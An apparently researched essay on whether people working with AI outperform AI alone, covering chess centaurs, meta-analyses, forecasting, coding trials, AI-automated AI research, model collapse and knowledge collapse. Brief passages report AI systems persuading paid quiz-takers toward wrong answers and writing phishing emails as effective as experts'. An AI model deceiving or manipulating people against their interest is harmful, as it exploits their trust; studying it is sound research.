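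Only the fourth session tested retained performance, and only 18 people came back for it. Nine of them had used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions and now wrote without it. Their brain activity was weaker than that recorded in another group during its third unaided essay. This was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the study, so the difference may be due to practice. The experiment can't show that they had become worse at writing or thinking.

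Surveys can't settle the matter either. Michael Gerlich (2025) questioned 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. He questioned everyone only once, so it could be that people who find reasoning hard or dull turn to AI more often. Age and education could also affect both AI use and scores. The younger people in his survey used AI more and scored lower, but they might have scored lower without it. He also relied partly on people's own accounts of their habits, and those who consider themselves careful reasoners may understate how much they use AI.

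Evidence on older technology points in the opposite direction but has the same weakness. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 411,000 people, with an average age of about 69. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment. In the studies that followed people over time, for about six years on average, users were also less likely to decline. The link remained when researchers allowed for education, income and health. But people often stop using a computer because their memory is already failing, and a few years of follow-up may be too short to exclude this, since dementia can develop over a decade or more. The people in these studies had also learned to reason long before they owned a smartphone, and few could have used one to do much of their thinking.

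## Whether people with AI outperform AI alone

Most people who use AI at work will continue to have it, so many forecasts depend more on what people can do with AI than on the skills they keep without it. If a person with AI outperforms the same AI working alone, machines have to pass a higher level than the flat line for unaided people. If the person adds nothing, comparing machines with people who have AI amounts to comparing the AI with itself, and the objection to the flat line is much weaker.

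### Three conditions to compare

To find out, researchers need to measure a person working alone, a machine working alone, and the two together. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, call the three results P(H), P(A) and P(H+A). They distinguish two kinds of gain:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation means that AI helps the person. Synergy means that the pair beats whichever of them is better alone.

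*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds with advice from an AI system that was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
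| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

AI helped people on both tasks, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Researchers would have missed this if they hadn't also tested the AI alone.

### Chess, from partnership to deference

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a chess program during the games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that they drew 3–3, though he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

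In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, people with computers dominated even the strongest machines, and a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs running three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov credited their skill in getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) gives a similar account, in which the person mainly chose between programs that gave conflicting advice.

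Tournament victories can depend on who enters, so the quality of the moves is a useful check. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances from the eight main freestyle events of 2005 to 2008, and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, when about 50 would be expected if the two groups were equally good. Their average error was slightly larger than the computers', although many of the computers had more time to think. So the teams probably had an advantage over the machines, but a smaller one than Kasparov's account suggests.

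The advantage disappeared as the programs improved. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament evidence that ability at ordinary chess predicted results less well once players had strong programs, while skill in choosing and tuning the programs began to matter. Programs later took over that job too. Marginal Revolution describes a system that combines up to ten versions of DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero, switches between them when one gets stuck, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

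*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) suggests why people stopped helping chess programs play better. The researchers paired Leela, a self-taught program of superhuman strength, with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and studied which partner should choose each move. In principle the pair could gain a lot, because the weaker partner sometimes had the better move. But an expert could recognise only a small fraction of these cases, and extra chess knowledge soon stopped helping.

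People contributed for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over each move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the American player Jon Edwards describes how he beat the Russian champion in 2017 with a prepared move that programs had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. He later won the world championship that ended in 2022. Edwards (2023) insists in *USA’s Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that people inspired and directed the long-term manoeuvres in his recent games, and that computers only checked them.

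His results in the final are weaker evidence than his account of the play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that he won two games and drew 14. One win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the tournament's other 120 games ended in an ordinary win. In an earlier final, 87 per cent of games were already draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). No program competed alone, so the draws can't show that the players added nothing, but their thousands of hours of work hardly ever changed a result.

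In chess, machines overtook the best human player in 1997, but people using machines could still outperform machines alone for about another ten years in games lasting a few hours, and for perhaps 20 years when they had days to think.

### Experiments in other fields

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They expressed each result in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and writing text. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

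The results varied widely between tasks. Pairs beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations where people did better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI did better. Pairs also did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27) when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, as in about 85 per cent of the results. They did better (+0.19) when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

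The method is slightly biased against the pairs because it compares them with the higher of the person's and the machine's solo scores. When the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher and tends to inflate that score. This could explain some of the small losses, but hardly a gap of half a standard deviation.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would do better because it is made for creating things, but so far it has not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks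 to 0.20 without the most unusual results.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that these experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the strongest models of 2026 are probably rare in those papers. As models improve, more tasks become like the hotel reviews, where the AI alone was better than the person, and fewer like the birds, where the person was better.

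### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams, at geopolitical forecasting. They admitted it was hard to say how much the prediction should allow for known human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

The earliest evidence supported them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises four contests on the site Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025, in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. The professionals did better in all four, with the largest gap in the last contest, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance.

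In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

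Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally forecast in teams and revise often. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

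Some of the AI systems' accuracy may also come from other people's forecasts. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the systems can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price they were shown. The leading AI system and the typical superforecaster came closest, so the typical superforecaster would have done about as well by copying the market price.

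Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not been disproved, because nobody has yet tested the newest systems against a trained team that can discuss and update its forecasts. But even if the prediction is right, it gives little support to the idea that people with AI outperform AI alone. If chance limits everyone's accuracy, as they argue, and machines have reached that limit, a person with AI can't forecast better than the AI alone.

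AI is also far quicker than people at research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

People probably still add most on questions that markets and past data don't answer well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI has yet to prove itself on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Specialists interviewed for that post thought AI was still worse at these than the best superforecasters. In a trial described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI assistant made 991 people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. That result doesn't show whether people with AI outperform AI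 alone, and the assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. To support that, it would have to show that the combination beats the same AI without them.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuasion. They pointed out that many persuasion tests only measure whether people believe a claim afterwards, and believing it has no consequences for them.

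In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid more than 1,200 Americans to take a quiz, with a bonus for accuracy, while chatting with a persuader trying to steer their answers. The persuader was either another person, who also earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz-takers chose a wrong answer about 46 per cent of the time when the AI argued for it and 35 per cent when a person did. The payments were small, however, and the human persuaders were untrained online recruits.

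Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people emails designed to make them click on a link, as criminals do to steal passwords. Ordinary junk mail got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails by AI alone each got 54 per cent, and emails that AI wrote with human help got 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54 and 56 per cent is less than one person.

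AI has outperformed untrained people at this kind of persuasion and equalled experts in one small trial. The prediction about trained people could still be right, but only barely, because the models in both trials are now old. Clicking a link or losing a small bonus is also very different from something like handing over one's savings, which researchers can't ethically test.

### Software developers

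In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and checking and correcting its work took up some of the time it saved.

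METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18 per cent for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, though both estimates were consistent with no change. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment.

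Neither trial had an AI-alone condition, so they measured augmentation, not synergy. In a separate test, METR gave an AI agent 18 tasks from the same projects. Its code passed the developers' own automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was good enough to use as it stood. In early 2025, people were therefore better than the AI and still got no faster with its help, which is not what one would expect from the average in the meta-analysis. Agents have since become able to finish many such tasks alone. A trial today would need an AI-alone condition, because a developer who works faster with AI than without it may still be slower than an agent working alone.

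### Proofs by agents and proofs by mathematicians

In autumn 2026 AI systems proved major mathematical results largely by themselves, although mathematicians had once seemed likely to stay ahead by combining their own ideas with a machine's calculations. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

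On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who is at Anthropic, released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. They wrote it with a great deal of help from AI. Their result is stronger than OpenAI's because a force of zero also counts as smooth. They and Matei Coiculescu proved the same for the related Euler equations.

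The two Navier–Stokes proofs are the closest thing to a comparison between agents and mathematicians using AI, but they can't show which does better. The teams proved different statements, used different systems and had different amounts of time and computing power. Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed an essential idea to the agents' proof as well.

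It is clearer that people are no longer needed to check such proofs. The agents and the mathematicians both produced versions that a computer can verify step by step, so a wrong proof fails even if no one notices the mistake. People still choose which problems are worth solving and make sure the statement the computer verifies is the one they meant.

### Recognising the machine's mistakes

Whether a person improves on a machine depends mainly on whether that person can tell when the machine is wrong. The formula used earlier for a person checking a tool, *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*, assumes that the person never spoils a right answer. Here *q* is the machine's chance of being right and *c* the person's chance of correcting a mistake. If the person also spoils right answers with probability *w*, the pair succeeds with probability

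*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*c*,

which is higher than *q* only if

*c*/*w* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

If a person corrects half of a machine's mistakes but spoils a tenth of its right answers, working together raises accuracy from 73 to 79 per cent when the machine alone is right 73 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 90 to 86 per cent when the machine alone is right 90 per cent of the time. To improve on a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, the person would have to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

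This explains why people can stop being useful without getting worse at the task. It also fits the meta-analysis, in which people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Doctors often fail to recognise when AI is right. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, and half of the doctors had GPT-4 to help. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote careful instructions for the model, while the doctors wrote their own, so part of the gap may reflect how well the doctors used GPT-4 rather than whether they trusted its answers.

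If an AI system completes a forecast in half an hour, an hour of human checking triples the total time. That delay may be worthwhile for a decision about war, but not for a thousand routine forecasts a day. Correspondence players had days to find moves that the programs had missed, but eventually even that was not enough time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve every action in a laboratory could similarly slow the work without making it more reliable. It suggests letting AI choose routine experiments and requiring human approval only for those that are dangerous or impossible to undo.

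## Whether machine progress depends on human ability

Machine progress may depend on people even where they no longer improve a machine's answers, because they design the next machine and write much of the text it learns from. If so, a change in human ability would alter the machine curve in a forecast as well as the human one. Design depends on what a few thousand AI researchers can do with the best tools of the day, while the text depends on the collective ability of the whole societies that write it.

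### Growth models in which ideas come from people

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes, so Kremer predicted that the population's growth rate would rise in proportion to its size. Population estimates going back a million years fit this prediction fairly well until the 1960s.

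He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 their level of technology matched their order of size, with Africa, Asia and Europe together the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Four regions would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

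Charles Jones (1995) objected that growth models of this kind predict too much. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but the economy did not grow any faster. He proposed instead that

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^φ,

where *A* is the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent φ shows how far existing ideas help people find new ones. When φ is below 1, ideas can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and the long-run rate is λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and 3 per cent more researchers each year, ideas grow by 6 per cent a year. If the number of researchers levels off, the growth rate sinks towards zero.

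Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured how much research effort steady progress takes. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth it produces per unit of effort has fallen 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues calculated effort by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so their figures include some spending on equipment.

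If AI research works the same way, it needs ever more research effort, and the supply of talented people will not grow forever. AI systems could supply the effort instead, but the work that people still do limits how much a project can speed up. Suppose agents do 80 per cent of the work on a project, ten times as fast as people. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times as fast. The human share of the project's time rises from 20 per cent to 71 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. The pace can therefore depend more on people even as they do less of the work.

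### How much of AI research AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

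OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

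Researchers at OpenAI still credit people with most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that they attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Ideas that emerge in conversation are hard to attribute, and people may overrate their own part.

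OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's people or 30 per cent of its computing power. If six people with agents achieve as much as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but the staff would give up a larger share of people than of computing power, which suggests that computing power is now the tighter limit. The supply of computing power also depends on people, including the engineers who design chips and the workers who build data centres.

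Research also takes judgement, which people in the field call research taste. It includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two on eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining. A person or AI system proposed experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them, on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts took part without AI advice, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. An AI system that matches the expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours of computing has a compute multiplier of 2.

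Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final results, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled at a steady rate, once every 14.6 months. Recent models seem to have become much quicker at reaching expert results, but their ability to surpass those results hasn't grown as fast.

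Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. Most either tuned a standard recipe or combined published methods, and none contained a component missing from the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the test provides little evidence about whether people are more inventive. The problems were also tidier than real research, because everyone could see a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half, but with so few problems, the drop could be due to chance.

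People appear to keep a clearer lead in deciding what is worth studying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this by asking which was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The test counts the experienced researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

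METR compared the cost of human and AI research in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 per cent speed-up cost about $2,500 in human work, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run. The two best achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and no model was cheaper than people on budgets above about $3,300. Newer models are now available, but the results fit the same pattern as *TasteVal*, with AI good value for the first improvements and less useful for later ones.

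### Whether AI progress has sped up

Replacing research labour should speed up AI progress unless something else limits it. At OpenAI, agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day within months. OpenAI's version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, starting in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods and versions of the index, but progress appears to have sped up by about a sixth, far less than the rise in agents' work.

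Pretraining gives a more dramatic picture. Its standard measure, pretraining loss, is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published its models' losses in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2, released less than a year after GPT-5.2, has a far lower loss.

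The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. If the acceleration is real, it might come from computing power, better data or human ideas as well as from AI's work. Pretraining is the one area where OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with ideas, which may be relevant.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic had METR's analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version, so outsiders can't check how much human work still limits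 the pace.

As of August 2026, no company had AI that kept building stronger successors with little human guidance. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Anthropic thought Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Across the industry, however, people were still choosing research goals, validating results, and overseeing the enormous computing infrastructure that leading models need.

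### Human writing as training material

Before a language model can do research, it has to learn from a great deal of text, most of it written by people. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that the world's public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, comes to about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), though the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3, released that year, on about 15 trillion. If training sets grow about 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

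People may also be posting less of the reasoning that AI developers can learn from. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, where others answered them in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts there fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, including Russian and Chinese ones. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners, so the site was losing more than easy questions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, warn that the reasoning once posted publicly may have moved to private chats and company websites. An AI developer can still learn from the chats on its own service if its users allow it, but other developers and the public can't.

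Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote, but this can go wrong. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this model collapse, and it happens because rare information disappears first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual fact, a sample of a thousand sentences will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it.

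In that experiment each generation's text replaced the previous one's, which is not how developers usually work. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. In the simplest case they analysed, replacing the data makes the error ten times as large after ten generations. Adding to the data makes the error only 1.55 times as large, and never more than about 1.64 times, however many generations follow. However, in other theoretical work, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

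Machine-made data is much more useful when something other than a model can check it. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) took a model trained on ordinary text and rewarded it only for correct final answers, without showing it any human solutions. The model's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Weston and Foerster (2025) describe machine-made data and AI systems that grade other models' answers as standard parts of building leading models. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test can reject mistakes, so a model can learn things that nobody has written down. In history or medicine, new knowledge still comes from archives, patients and experiments, and mostly reaches models through people's writing.

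### When shared knowledge fails

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI could lead people to stop adding to their shared knowledge. Each generation needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, is useful only for the case at hand, and only to someone who also has general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to the profession's general knowledge. Only later doctors benefit from that addition, so doctors work only as hard as their own cases justify.

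AI agents enter the model as advisers on particular cases. Their advice improves today's decisions but makes it less worthwhile for people to work the case out themselves, so people contribute less general knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is how precisely a community knows the general facts, then in the next generation

1/*X*ₙₑₓₜ = 1/(*X* + *a*) + *v*,

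where *a* is what everyone's efforts add and *v* is how much the world changes. Suppose *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 5. Then *X* can stay at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If people rely on AI and their efforts add only 1, *X* eventually settles at 2.7. In the full model it would fall further, because people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying their own cases, and so make even less effort.

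Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. Below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. Above 4, the community can end up with plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. In that case, once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting level. Four is high compared with the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay, which economists usually put below 1, although learning may respond differently. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured the elasticity for learning. It is probably lower in professions such as medicine, which require years of training regardless of the trainee's motivation.

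People's welfare in the model rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who deliberately makes the advice less accurate. By their formulas, in very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than four-fifths of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error. Kallel and El Louadi think such a policy is politically impossible and would rather improve how people collect and share knowledge, and better sharing always helps in the model.

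Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Besides Stack Overflow, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia, where people read and write less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But people might use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they learn, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are all alike and do not overlap. Real generations do overlap, and older people who learned without AI can still teach. That could slow a collapse, though perhaps not prevent one after the last of them has died.

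The basic model also assumes that AI never discovers general knowledge, but AI has already done so in mathematics, as the proofs of 2026 show. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for machine discoveries in an extension, general knowledge never falls to zero. More accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, as long as the machines can't fully replace human learning.

The model's most important assumption for forecasting machine intelligence is that the AI's accuracy is fixed. The AI keeps giving equally good advice while human knowledge disappears, and people fail because they can no longer use that advice. The model therefore shows how AI could reduce collective ability, but not that machine progress would slow as a result. Kallel and El Louadi suggest a link between the two, since AI draws on the same stock of knowledge, but they don't estimate its strength.

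*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs while people learn from the system. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's beliefs. Several systems that each learn from local or specialised data do better than a single global one.

### Which dependence is shrinking

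Machine progress depends much less than it did on people to write code, watch training runs and design routine experiments. It still depends on them to choose problems, to notice when a result is wrong and, according to OpenAI's staff, to come up with most of the main ideas. Models need less and less new human text where a computer can check the answers, but they still need it elsewhere, and there is little evidence yet of how much it would hurt progress if people published less.

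The best test of the first kind of dependence would be the comparison used earlier for people working with AI. A laboratory could give two teams of agents the same computing power and the same amount of time, have experienced researchers direct only one team, and compare the models they produce. No laboratory has published such a trial. Until one does, the useful signs are how often people have to intervene in successful tasks and how many of the central ideas in each new model come from people. The amount of work agents produce is a poor sign, because it can grow many times over while progress barely changes.

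For text, researchers could test models on programming tools released after people stopped posting programming questions publicly. If models handle these tools as well as older ones using only the manuals and the results of running code, they no longer need the public discussions. If they do worse, and training on more machine-made examples doesn't close the gap, the loss of human writing is already slowing their progress.

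## What each answer does to a forecast of machine intelligence

A forecaster has to define how well people perform before predicting when machines will surpass them. Few published forecasts specify whether those people are allowed to use AI. That choice mattered little while AI could do only a small part of most jobs, but it can now shift the predicted date by years and change what surpassing people would mean.

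### The human baseline in surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey that 352 machine-learning researchers answered. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" describes the machines, as a glossary from AI Impacts confirms, and means that nobody helps them. The definition leaves open whether the workers may use AI.

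If the workers have no AI, machines reach the milestone by beating people who use ordinary tools. If the workers have the best AI of the day, they can pass on its answers, so the comparison depends mainly on cost. Machines then reach the milestone once a worker adds less value than the worker is paid.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put the same definition to researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found the year before. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Researchers who gave a probability for each of several years put the 50 per cent point 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 per cent date moved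 to 2116. The researchers also expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years later. A modest change in human ability would be hard to notice among errors this large.

Other surveys tie the baseline to a date. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 50 per cent chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do almost all the tasks that people "can currently do". An older questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), set a lower bar by requiring machines to do most professions at least as well as a typical human.

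The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, gives the most explicit definition. An AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, "based on 2025 performance", on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050.

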